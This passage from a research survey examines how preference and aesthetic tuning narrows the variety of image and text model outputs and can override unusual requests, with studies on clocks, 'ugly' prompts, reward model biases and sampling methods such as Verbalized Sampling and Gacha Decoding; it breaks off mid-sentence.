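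- **Rare pairs of things.** Scores were 0.92 to 0.99 for common pairs and 0.80 to 0.90 for pairs that rarely appear together. The models could combine unfamiliar things fairly well when no law was involved.
- **Rules applied to simple symbols.** Altered rules lowered scores by at most 0.12, but even the ordinary rules scored only 0.19 to 0.61. Most of the difficulty was in drawing the consequences of any rule.
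- **Descriptions in place of names.** Replacing the names of key objects or features with descriptive phrases raised every model's score, but only by 0.01 to 0.09. Habits attached to particular words seem to matter a little.

A tester checking whether a model ignores unusual requests should therefore state the result in the prompt. If the prompt gives only the new law, the model could simply have failed to work out the result.

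In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) used human judges in a smaller test of five Flux and Stable Diffusion models. When the prompt reversed a normal relationship between things, no model succeeded more than 7% of the time. When the prompt ruled something out, the models succeeded 18% to 46% of the time. The researchers wrote these prompts to provoke failures, so the rates are lower than users would normally see.

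### Clocks and wine glasses

Advertisements usually show watches at ten past ten, and image models tend to do the same. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, tested 20 current models in October 2026. Every prompt asked for three identical clocks, and the requested times were 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20.

| What the prompt gave | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 | Single clocks at 10:10 |
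|---|---|---|---|
| No time | – | 69% | 74% |
| The times in digits | 34% | 21% | 25% |
| The position of each hand in words | 30% | 18% | 22% |
| The same words and a drawing of the clocks | 75% | 2% | 5% |

OpenAI's GPT 2.5 Flare and Sunburst drew every requested time correctly. Willison (2026) reported their release in September in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*. When the prompt gave the times in digits, Seedream 5 Pro also made no mistakes, but 11 of the 20 models never got all three clocks right.

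In Cazzaniga's counts, the models got 309 clocks wrong when the prompt gave the time in digits, and 136 of those clocks showed 10:10. Three models, Flux.2 Max, Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5, produced 81 of the 136 because they drew 10:10 on every clock regardless of the prompt. For the other 17 models, asking for another time reduced the share of clocks at 10:10 from 69% to 12%, and only about a quarter of their errors showed 10:10. Most models' errors came from moving the hands to the wrong place.

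How often a model defaulted to 10:10 was also a poor predictor of whether it followed the prompt. Seedream 5 Pro drew 24 of 27 clocks at 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, yet it followed every request that gave the time in digits. Ideogram 4.5 drew only 6 of 27 at 10:10 and followed none of them when the time was given in digits. Across the 20 models, the correlation between the number of default clocks at 10:10 and the number of fully correct pictures is −0.24, or +0.19 without OpenAI's two models. Narrow defaults clearly don't determine which models fail, though a moderate correlation could still exist, since the test covered so few models and only nine pictures from each.

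Older open models did much worse. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) found that Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1 placed both clock hands within 6° of the requested time in fewer than 1% of pictures. The average error was close to 90°. For the times tested, hand positions unrelated to the request would give an average error of exactly 90°, so the result is consistent with hands placed at random or always set to 10:10. The same models had similar trouble with fractions of a pizza or pie. About 20% of their pictures came within 0.10 of the requested fraction, compared with about 19% expected if the fraction shown were unrelated to the request.

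The evidence on wine glasses consists mostly of single examples. OpenRouter's *Media benchmarks* includes a glass filled to the brim because nearly every wine photograph shows a glass about a third full. Rapidata's *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses* describes an attempt to train a model specifically for this case. In one published demonstration, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 filled the glass to the top and drew a clock close to the requested 3:50, but a single picture doesn't give a success rate. In *Follow Up*, a user reports that Nano Banana 2 was asked for a full glass and drew one filled to what most restaurants would call full. That is a reasonable reading of "full", so a fair test has to specify wine level with the rim.

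### Missing knowledge or a return to the usual form?

An image model may omit a requested feature because it has not learned the word, because it cannot draw the feature, or because it produces the usual form even though it can draw the feature. The following checks help distinguish these explanations.

1. **Record what the model drew instead.** Sort the pictures into the requested feature, the usual form and anything else. If nearly all the failures show the usual form, as with MAI Image 2.5, the model has probably reverted. Scattered failures suggest a lack of skill or a misread prompt.
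2. **Look for the feature in pictures from open prompts.** Its presence there shows skill, but its absence proves little, because a model may draw a feature only on request.
3. **Describe the feature in other words.** If "dog" works and "aso" doesn't, the model is missing a word. It also helps to point out the mistake and ask again. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) gave ChatGPT three chances at each picture in this way. Success on a later attempt shows that the skill was there.
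4. **Attach a simple drawing.** With a drawing of the clocks, MAI Image 2.5 went from no correct pictures to nine out of nine. It could draw the hands in those positions, but it had ignored both the digits and the description in words. Krea 2 still got none right, so it either could not draw the times or could not use the drawing.
5. **Read any text that the model writes before drawing.** *UReason* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly reasoned that a finished iced coffee would leave only melting ice, but the picture still got a feature wrong. In such a case the model has understood the request, and the fault comes later.

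The drawing supplies the answer, so a model that copies the hands correctly may still be unable to show 2:35 without it. Some models also copied the drawing's flat look, which may have made the clocks easier to draw.

If the model is open, fine-tuning can give further evidence. Güzelant and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on clock pictures. When the model received the requested time only as text, accuracy stayed below 1%. When they supplied the angles of the hands as numbers in a special code, accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%. The model could learn to draw the hands in almost any position, so the main obstacle was getting the time from the text into the picture. But fine-tuning can teach a model new abilities as well as reveal existing ones. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) reports that training on pictures of objects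 in different states improved results by an average of 24.6% on objects outside the training set. Either the models already had some of this ability or they learned a general skill.

None of these checks shows whether guidance caused a reversion. To test that, the tester has to generate pictures at several guidance scales, sort them the same way, and see whether the usual form becomes more common as the scale rises.

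### When the automatic judge is wrong

Automatic judges are least reliable on pictures of unusual requests, which are the ones that matter here. In early trials, Lei and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL sometimes gave high scores to ordinary-looking pictures when the prompt had asked for something impossible, so they gave it stricter instructions. Even then, its agreement with people was 0.77 for ordinary scenes and 0.70 for altered ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Gemini-3-Pro's agreement fell from 0.71 to 0.58 when the prompt stated the altered result.

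Hayes and colleagues found that VQAScore tends to give all pictures high scores and is poor at identifying the tasks that models usually fail. DIMCIM partly avoids this by subtracting the scores for the other features, which cancels out a scoring model's general tendency to score high. Subtraction can't correct for a scoring model that confuses two features on the list, such as open and closed wings. Teotia and colleagues got consistent findings with other scoring models, but those could have the same weakness.

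Judges can also disagree widely about a simple fact. Güzelant and colleagues had three programs read the same 960 generated clocks. Claude Opus 5 rated 47% of them correct, GPT-5.6 rated 51% correct, and a program built to read clocks rated 78% correct. Cazzaniga's two AI readers agreed on 96% of clocks, but no person has checked a random sample of the clocks they agreed on.

Asking people whether they like a picture can't replace this comparison. Simonen and colleagues replaced "raven" with a nonsense word in one prompt, then showed the resulting picture to 48 people alongside the original wording. The raters gave it 4.9 out of 7, slightly above the 4.6 for a picture made from its true prompt. Human raters need a specific question, such as "Is there a raven?"

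A tester can first check an automatic judge on real photographs of both the requested feature and the usual form. If it can't distinguish a real bird with closed wings from one with open wings, its scores for generated birds can't be trusted. Even if it passes, people should label a sample of generated pictures for each feature, so that the tester can correct the compliance rates with the same formula used for text judges.

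## Testing whether aesthetic tuning overrides the prompt

The image tests so far compared finished models with one another, so they could not show whether preference tuning makes a model ignore requests. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* by comparing image models tuned for beauty with the versions they were tuned from. They asked the models for pictures that most people would call ugly. Requests for blur or gloom are hard for a tuned model because following them can lower the score that the tuning was meant to raise.

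### Asking for a bad picture

Guo and colleagues took 300 captions from COCO and randomly picked two to four visual qualities for each, such as clarity, lighting, colour or emotion. They looked up what counted as "bad" for those qualities in the guidelines for an existing set of human ratings. They then had a language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, rewrite each caption as a prompt for an image with those "bad" traits, such as blur, clashing colours, deep shadow or loneliness.

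Each image model generated one picture from the plain caption and one from the rewritten prompt. Qwen3-VL-235B then judged which picture fitted the rewritten prompt better. The image model succeeded if the judge chose the picture made from that prompt, and a tie counted as a failure.

This test is lenient, since a model can succeed by making the picture only slightly blurrier. A model that ignored the added traits could also succeed by luck in up to half of the pairs, depending on how often the judge called a tie. The success rates are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often each one complied.

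### What the models drew

The last two columns of the table give average scores from HPSv3, a reward model trained on people's choices between pictures. HPSv3 scored both pictures against the plain caption, so a low score in the last column means the image model made its picture less attractive when asked.

| Model | Tuned for | Success | Score, plain caption | Score, rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
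| Flux Dev | (starting model) | 56% | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | Beauty, with some prompt matching | 36% | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| PrefFlux | Complex prompts | 60% | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| Flux Krea | One team's own taste | 78% | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| SDXL | (starting model) | 72% | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Playground 2.5 | Beauty | 58% | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| SD3.5M | (starting model) | 71% | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| SD3.5M-GenEval | Following prompts | 72% | 11.5 | 6.6 |
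| SD3.5M-PickScore | Beauty | 69% | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana | (undisclosed) | 99% | 12.1 | 2.7 |

DanceFlux did worst. About 64% of the time, the picture it made from the rewritten prompt matched that prompt no better than the one it made from the plain caption. Its success rate was 20 percentage points below Flux Dev's, and Playground's was 14 points below SDXL's. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

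The third model tuned for beauty, SD3.5M-PickScore, succeeded almost as often as its starting model, and the two-point drop was not significant (p = 0.57). But when asked for ugly pictures, it produced ones that scored 10.7, compared with 6.5 before tuning. Its scores usually moved in the requested direction, but by less than before tuning, and a count of successes doesn't measure the size of the change.

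Flux Krea's developers also tuned it on preferences, yet it did best in its family. They started from a rawer version of Flux, whereas Flux Dev had probably already had some tuning for beauty. Guo and colleagues suggest that Krea's tuning was lighter, or that aiming at one team's taste instead of the general public's left more room for odd requests. The comparison can't separate these explanations. Tuning for prompt-following raised success by two to four points, too little to count as a clear benefit.

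How attractive a model's default images are does not explain the failures either. Flux Dev, Flux Krea and Nano Banana scored nearly the same on plain captions, but followed unusual requests 56%, 78% and 99% of the time.

Guo and colleagues also took ugly pictures that Nano Banana had drawn correctly and had DanceFlux and Flux Krea redraw them from the same rewritten prompt. The HPSv3 score rose by 3.1 points for DanceFlux and 2.2 for Flux Krea, so DanceFlux removed more of the ugliness even though it started from a correct picture. Part of each increase is probably a selection effect, because the researchers had chosen input pictures with low scores.

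### Three hundred prompts and one judge

With 300 prompts, each success rate has a margin of error of about six points. That is precise enough to establish DanceFlux's drop, but not to rule out a modest drop for SD3.5M-PickScore. The small number of models is a greater limitation, because only three models tuned for beauty could be compared with their starting models. Two showed clear drops, and the result for the third was unclear.

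The judge is a more serious worry, because Qwen3-VL-235B both wrote the rewritten prompts and decided which pictures satisfied them. As a check, 18 people labelled a sample of 40. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.80, and the judge matched people 85% of the time on the success-or-failure question. But the researchers had removed pictures that might upset the volunteers, so the check is least informative about gloomy pictures.

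Random mistakes by the judge are more likely to hide a difference between models than to create one. If the judge marked 15% of successes as failures and 15% of failures as successes, the true success rates would be about 59% for Flux Dev and 30% for DanceFlux, a gap of about 28 points instead of the measured 20. A second judge, a smaller network trained to rate visual qualities without seeing any prompt, also rated DanceFlux's pictures as more conventionally attractive than Flux Dev's.

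### Which picture earns the higher score

If the reward causes the failure, reward models should score the wrong picture higher even when given the unusual prompt. Guo and colleagues tested this by giving seven scoring models the rewritten prompt with both pictures, excluding pairs the judge had marked as ties. CLIP-L and BLIP-L were trained only to match pictures with text. The other five were trained on human preferences, as was the original HPS, which the researchers also list. They used GPT-5-Chat as an outside check on the judge.

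| Scorer | Higher score for the picture that fits the prompt |
|---|---|
| BLIP-L (text matching) | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L (text matching) | 91.3% |
| GPT-5-Chat (general chatbot) | 85.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

Several of the reward models began as copies of CLIP or BLIP, which are small, old networks. CLIP and BLIP usually picked the image that matched the prompt, so the prompts were not too hard to understand, and the later preference training is the more likely source of the reward models' errors. The argument is less direct for HPSv3 because it started from Qwen2-VL, which Guo and colleagues did not test in its original state.

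The test also lacks a control for scorers that simply favour blurry pictures. CLIP-L's accuracy and F1 score together imply that the picture from the rewritten prompt was the right answer in roughly nine out of ten pairs, so such a scorer would do very well regardless of the prompt. Scoring each pair against the plain caption too would rule this out. HPSv3's poor result stands even without the control, because it gave the cleaner picture the higher score in most pairs where the other picture matched the prompt.

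The scores also help to explain the difference between two of the tuned models. PickScore gave the higher score to the picture that followed the prompt in 85% of pairs, and tuning on it barely changed the success rate. HPSv2.1 gave that picture the higher score in only 56.5% of pairs, and the success rate of DanceFlux, which was tuned mainly on HPSv2.1, fell by 20 points. The compliance threshold for preference tuning would predict this pattern, although two cases with different starting models are weak evidence. DanceFlux's reward also included a CLIP score for matching the prompt, but that was not enough to prevent the drop.

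### Angry faces

In a narrower experiment, Guo and colleagues generated happy faces, then edited them to look angry, fearful or sad while trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt described anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face higher only 19% of the time. It was right for 32% of fearful faces and 44% of sad ones, compared with 79% to 96% for BLIP. Technical quality is unlikely to explain this result, because the edits were not meant to add blur or noise.

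The researchers then had image models draw faces from prompts that mentioned the emotion only once. These are BLIP's scores for how well the pictures showed it:

| Model | Happy | Angry | Fearful | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| DanceFlux | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

DanceFlux got better at happy faces and worse at the other three. The gap between happy faces and the average of the rest grew from almost nothing to 0.29. This comparison is close to the matched one recommended for language models, and it is the study's best evidence that tuning overrode particular requests instead of making the model worse at following prompts in general.

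### Ratings with the disagreement removed

The way HPSv3's training data was chosen may have contributed to its bias. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) took some of the data for *HPSv3* from choices that Midjourney users had already made between pictures. For the other pairs, 9 to 19 people compared the pictures, and the researchers trained only on pairs with more than 95% confidence among the raters. If confidence means the share who agreed, one dissenter was enough to exclude a pair, since 18 out of 19 is 94.7%. The paper also mentions a 90% threshold, which would allow one dissenter in ten.

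Either rule removes most of the compared pairs on which raters' tastes differ. If each of nine raters had an 80% chance of choosing the same picture, all nine would agree only about 13% of the time. An ugly picture that fits its prompt is likely to split raters, because some would choose it for the fit and others would choose the better-looking alternative. Raters also had to match professional artists' choices on 16 of 20 test pairs before they could take part. The real photographs in the dataset came from the top 10% of each category by an automatic beauty score.

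Nobody has shown that this filtering caused the bias, and the Midjourney choices were not filtered this way. A direct test would be to train the same reward model with and without the disputed pairs. The filter is sensible, since disagreement can come from careless rating as well as differences in taste.

### Paintings and photographs

Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 real artworks, using factual captions written by Qwen3-VL-235B. Some reward models rated them below the output of early image generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4. HPSv3 gave Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* a score of 1.73, while ordinary pictures by Nano Banana averaged 12.1. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster on the same project, extends the test to 2,928 real photographs. Its examples, which include a painterly blur and a ghostly picture of horses, all received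 strongly negative scores.

This evidence is weaker than the paired tests. Reward models are trained largely on generated pictures, so they may score a painting low because it is unfamiliar. None of the scorers was tested on the Matisse against a prettier picture that fitted the caption less well. Guo and colleagues reply that a generator tuned on these scores would learn to avoid such styles whatever the reason for the low scores. That is a fair point about the effects of tuning, but it doesn't show whether the low scores come from an aesthetic preference or from unfamiliarity.

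The poster also compares DanceFlux with Flux Krea on prompts about war, pollution and inequality. HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's picture higher in all 20 pairs, but the researchers argue that DanceFlux had removed the criticism from its pictures. They call this a form of "censorship", which they define by effect, not intention. They didn't score how critical the pictures were because they think no objective measure exists, so this claim rests on examples that readers must judge for themselves.

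### Other tests of the same tuning

No other team appears to have repeated the experiment with the same prompts, but two have tested DanceGRPO, the method behind DanceFlux, on other explicit requests. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,200 prompts for *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, each naming a feature of a face, an art style, a layout or a tone. Because the prompts ask for different things, a model that follows them has to produce varied pictures. The researchers tuned FLUX.1-dev with two methods and also ran GenEval, a standard test of whether pictures match requests such as counts, colours and positions.

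| Model and reward | Range of styles | Range of tones | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev before tuning | 0.179 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.130 | 0.259 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.044 | 0.168 | 0.517 |
| DanceGRPO, HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.108 | 0.344 | 0.581 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.133 | 0.316 | 0.636 |

Both methods reduced the range of styles and tones, and the tuned models sometimes drew their usual glossy picture when the prompt asked for black and white. Adding CLIP to the reward recovered part of the loss on most measures. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to show these two at their best. But their results with that method support blaming the reward, because the range of styles rose to 0.253 when they corrected the bias in HPSv2.1's scores before tuning on them.

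*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop on GenEval after DanceGRPO, from 0.678 to 0.585. GenEval's requests are mostly ordinary, so this tuning also weakens prompt-following in general. Some of DanceFlux's trouble with ugly pictures could come from this general weakening, which is why the contrast between happy and angry faces matters.

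### Variety can halve while compliance holds

Reinforcement learning on these rewards also makes pictures much more alike. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, tuned two Stable Diffusion models and measured the Vendi score on a fixed set of prompts:

| Model and reward | Before tuning | After tuning | After tuning with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 79.0 | 36.9 | 43.7 |
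| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 | 79.0 | 40.8 | 44.1 |
| SD3.5M, PickScore | 72.7 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| SD3.5M, HPSv2 | 72.7 | 33.8 | 35.7 |

The penalty for moving away from the starting model restored little. Liu and colleagues point out that training applies the penalty only to pictures the model still draws. Once it stops drawing a certain kind of picture, nothing in the training signal brings that kind back.

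Both this study and the one by Guo and colleagues include SD3.5M tuned on PickScore. Its variety fell by half, while its success rate on requests for ugly images fell only from 71% to 69%. The two teams may have trained their versions for different lengths of time, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is still good evidence that a large loss of variety need not bring a comparable loss of compliance. Compliance seems to depend more on which images the reward model scores highly when a prompt asks for something unusual.

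### Should one score stand for everyone's taste?

Ma and colleagues told their raters to consider beauty, fit to the prompt and overall coherence together, and HPSv3 receives the prompt as an input. Defending a low score for an ugly picture on the grounds that developers built these reward models to measure beauty would therefore work only if the score measured beauty alone. A single score that mixes the three criteria gives no fixed rule for what should happen when they conflict.

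Separate scores can also conflict. *POET* (2025) describes a program that rewrites users' prompts before an image model draws them. Adding a reward for beauty raised the beauty score from 0.476 to 0.818 but lowered the score for matching the original prompt from 0.561 to 0.424, apparently because the program added objects and ornament that made the main subject less prominent.

Discarding the beauty score would leave only text matching, which *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) argues is a poor guide to quality on its own. It also argues that a model should be able to keep improving a picture once it fits the prompt. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) gives the prompt priority. Its reward for matching the prompt ignores beauty and caps the score of any picture that fails the most important criteria. Whether this protects a request for a gloomy picture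 depends on whether "gloomy" counts as one of those criteria. The same system has a separate reward for attractive faces, which could work against a request for a plain one.

Another defence is that most users want attractive pictures. That is a good reason to make them the default, but a weak one when someone has asked for the opposite, and Nano Banana's results show that a model can do both. It is also doubtful that these rewards measure what people find attractive. In tests by Shen and colleagues, DanceGRPO raised the HPSv2.1 score, but the share of pictures that human raters called excellent fell from 9.8% to 8.5% for beauty and from 8.2% to 5.3% for realism. The researchers also describe biases that have little to do with taste. For example, HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish pictures, and PickScore to purple ones. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning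 and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats exploiting a reward's quirks in this way as a general risk of tuning too hard against an imperfect score.

Guo and colleagues object to a universal reward even if it measures average taste perfectly, because a model cannot infer what a particular user wants from an average. They propose letting users set how strongly the general preference applies and recruiting more varied raters. The experiments support the first proposal better than the second. They show that a general preference can override explicit requests, and users could reduce this effect if they controlled the preference's strength. The experiments did not test whether more varied raters would produce a reward model that favors outputs that follow the prompt.

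## Recovering variety when generating

When a model produces too many wooden tables, the first test is to ask it for a glass one. If it produces one, only its default diversity is low, and the simplest remedy is to name the wanted features. For example, sixteen prompts, four for each of four materials, will give an even mixture more reliably than any sampling setting. The methods below are mainly for people who want variety but can't list the alternatives in advance. If the model doesn't produce a glass table when asked, these methods may help only by generating a wider range of attempts, from which a person or a program can pick one that follows the prompt.

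### Why raising the temperature often fails

Temperature acts on every token, but a text has only a few places where a different word leads to a different idea. Suppose a joke's opening depends on one such choice, and the most likely option leads the runner-up by 14 points, about the gap Jang and colleagues measured in GPT-4o. The runner-up would need a temperature of about 6.4 to have a 10% chance. At an ordinary step where a nonsensical token trails the right one by 10 points, that temperature raises the chance of nonsense from 0.005% to 17%. A text with 100 such steps would have less than one chance in a hundred million of avoiding nonsense.

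In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how raising the temperature affects variety and quality in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They calculated the Vendi score (the effective number of different outputs) only among answers that scored at least 95% of the model's usual quality on the same prompt. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the score for chat answers from 2.62 to 3.06. For stories, the score barely changed, from 6.26 to 6.32, while the share that passed the quality check fell from 74.5% to 52.1%. At temperature 3, even when the model could choose only from the 20 most likely tokens, the score for stories fell from 5.25 to 0.44 because so few were good enough to count.

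Prompts for an image model were an exception. When GPT-OSS expanded short prompts into detailed ones at temperature 3, the variety of the pictures rose from 4.01 to 4.93. This may be because an image model can still draw something acceptable from a clumsy description.

### Verbalized Sampling

Verbalized Sampling changes the prompt instead of the token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues proposed it along with their account of typicality bias, and they give this example: "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities. Tell me a joke about coffee." The user can keep all five jokes or pick one at random.

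The method works even if tuning has left the model able to give only its most likely answer to each prompt. When the prompt asks for one joke, that answer is the most typical joke. When it asks for five jokes with probabilities, the answer is a typical list of five different jokes. Tuning may therefore make the model's lists similar to one another while the jokes within each list still differ.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the model's most likely list of answers approximates the range it learned in pretraining. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list US states with probabilities and averaged ten replies. The averages were close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12. When they asked for one state at a time, the model kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. The match with the corpus is good evidence for a simple set like the states, but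 no such count exists for the range of possible stories.

For their main test, Zhang and colleagues used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes. They collected 30 answers per prompt, five per call, from models in the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The table shows the average distance in meaning between answers, as a percentage.

| What the prompt asked for | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
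|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Reasoning first, then five with probabilities | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Asking for five answers with probabilities gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one. But asking for a plain list without probabilities gave about 60% of that gain for stories, two thirds for poems and nearly 90% for jokes.

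Human raters found a similar pattern when they scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Pairs of jokes scored 1.83 with direct requests, 2.93 with a plain list and 3.01 with probabilities. For poems, the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. The paper's headline improvement of 25.7% in "human evaluation scores" matches the poems' rise from 1.90 to 2.39, so it refers to how different the poems seemed, not how good they were.

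#### Keeping the answers good

Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge quality. The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, but less in larger models. Asking the model to reason first, or to supply further batches over several turns, mostly avoided the drop. Quality also fell when they asked for too many answers in a single call, so they requested five creative pieces at a time.

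On 40 questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, the share of known answers that appeared in 100 responses rose from 10% to 67%. The share of correct responses fell only from 100% to 96%. A plain list did almost as well, covering 64% of the known answers with the same accuracy.

The prompt can also set how unusual the answers should be, for example by asking for responses with probabilities below 0.1. In tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower thresholds gave more variety. The stated probabilities work as an instruction, but they don't show how often the model would give each answer by itself. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared stated probabilities with repeated answers for travel destinations. Repeated requests for one destination produced almost no variety at temperature 0.2 or 1.0, while a single request for a distribution produced 34 or 35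 destinations.

Verbalized Sampling also works alongside temperature adjustments. Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 when generating poems and found that the method balanced variety and quality better than asking directly or asking for a plain list.

### Do the probabilities matter?

Later tests cast doubt on whether asking for probabilities helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all possible answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, adding probabilities raised coverage slightly for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from 92.4% to 93.8%, but lowered it for GPT-4o, from 92.8% to 87.2%.

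Geng and colleagues ran a larger comparison on newer models. Their results for Claude Opus 4.8, with 256 outputs per prompt, again count variety only among outputs that passed the quality check:

| Method | Chat | Stories | Pictures | Stories that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per request | 1.84 | 5.53 | 2.98 | 79.5% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 4.10 | 6.91 | 3.58 | 46.8% |
| Plain list | 7.87 | 5.65 | 6.78 | 19.0% |
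| Gacha Decoding | 13.12 | 11.84 | 10.03 | 97.8% |

The plain list beat Verbalized Sampling on chat and pictures but lost on stories. The order was the same for GPT-5.5 and two open models. Geng and colleagues tuned the number of answers per list and drew far more answers in total, which they suggest is why lists did better than in the original study. Most of the listed stories failed the quality check, which shows the limit of long lists.

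A practical starting point is therefore a plain list for short answers and Verbalized Sampling for stories. Giving each item in a list its own instruction may also help. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email assistants, required many rewordings of the same messages, but asking for them one at a time kept producing the same stock opening. The researchers instead asked for six rewordings per call, each with a different assigned framing, and kept the acceptable one whose opening words they had used least. They call this Verbalized Sampling, although their description mentions framings and not probabilities.

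### Choosing ideas at random outside the model

In Gacha Decoding, the method that Geng and colleagues propose, the model suggests alternatives and an ordinary random-number generator chooses among them. To write a story about a dog, the program takes these steps:

1. The model names up to four decisions that will shape the story, such as the setting and the narrator.
2. It lists at least 32 options for the first decision, and the random-number generator picks one.
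3. It lists options for the next decision that fit the choices so far, and the generator picks again.
4. After the last decision, the model proposes eight complete ideas. The generator picks one and the model writes the story.

When Opus had to choose at random from its own lists without the outside generator, it favoured options near the middle, and the variety of its chat answers fell from 10.61 to 5.34. With the generator, answers stay varied even when the model always takes its top-scoring token. In that setting, GPT-OSS lost 4.6% of its variety on chat with the generator and 37% with Verbalized Sampling, which still needs sampling randomness to make its lists differ.

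Gacha Decoding turns a request for variety into a series of explicit requests, so it depends on how well the model follows them. Geng and colleagues tested this on five Qwen 3.5 models. On chat and pictures, models that scored higher on a test of instruction-following tended to give less varied answers to ordinary prompts, but more varied ones with Gacha Decoding. The first trend is further evidence that a model can have narrow defaults and still follow instructions well.

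Gacha takes more model calls than listing to produce similarly varied answers. With the steps above, one chat answer takes seven calls. Geng and colleagues report that about 55 Gacha answers from Opus were as varied as 256 answers from lists. Those 55 answers take about 385 calls, whereas 256 listed answers take at most 128, even with only two answers per list. Many Gacha calls return only short options, so the difference in computation is smaller than the difference in calls.

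Extra variety also made some outputs worse. The share of valid chat answers from Opus fell from 95% to 80%. The average quality score for pictures, which measured how well they matched the user's original prompt, fell from 0.88 to 0.82. The model invented details that sometimes replaced what the user had asked for, so anyone using the method on an unusual request should repeat the requested feature in the final step.

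### Can a prompt undo what training did?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their Olmo 3 study that the loss of variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning by changes made only while the model is generating. The results for Verbalized Sampling seem to contradict this, but the two teams tested different remedies. Karouzos and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning but still asked for one answer at a time. That change failed on most tasks, but other prompts could still work.

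Zhang and colleagues tested their prompting method, Verbalized Sampling, on poems at each tuning stage of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The base model's variety score was 45.4. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed near 30 throughout tuning. After DPO, the model kept 67% of the base model's variety with Verbalized Sampling and 24% with direct requests, so the method recovered a little over half of the variety lost in tuning.

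The conclusion by Karouzos and colleagues is therefore too general, but it is partly right. Someone who asks for one poem still gets the narrow default, and even the better prompt didn't recover a third of the base model's variety. The scores also don't measure whether the recovered poems resemble the base model's, because two sets can be equally varied and have nothing in common. Running Verbalized Sampling on the Olmo 3 checkpoints with the same 15 tasks would test the disagreement directly.

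### Changing the guidance

The simplest way to recover variety in image models is to lower the guidance scale, which reduces the extra weight given to the prompt at each generation step. However, lower scales also made Flow-Int worse at drawing requested features. Other methods try to improve this trade-off by changing when guidance is applied or its direction.

**Applying guidance only at middle noise levels** could help recover variety, because strong early guidance reduces variety in layout and strong late guidance reduces variety in detail. The program uses plain conditional sampling at the start, turns guidance on for the middle steps, and turns it off for the last ones. Jin and colleagues report that varying the guidance over time improved both quality and diversity. The unguided steps also take less computation, because they don't need a second prediction without the prompt.

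**Condition annealing (CADS)** adds random noise to the numerical form of the prompt without changing the guidance formula. The noise is strong at first and fades as generation proceeds, so the program starts each picture from a slightly different, blurred version of the request and later uses the exact one.

**Adaptive projected guidance (APG)** splits the guidance push at each step into two parts. It keeps one and shrinks the other, which points in the same direction as the model's current estimate of the finished picture and mainly strengthens colours and contrast. APG therefore addresses the garish look of strongly guided pictures more directly than their sameness. Metzer and colleagues included APG in their tests of two FLUX.2 models with the prompt "a photo of a zebra", and report that alternatives to ordinary guidance can give a better trade-off between alignment and naturalness.

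**Guidance by a weaker model.** Ordinary guidance pushes away from what the model would draw without a prompt. This method pushes away from what a smaller or less trained model would draw with the same prompt:

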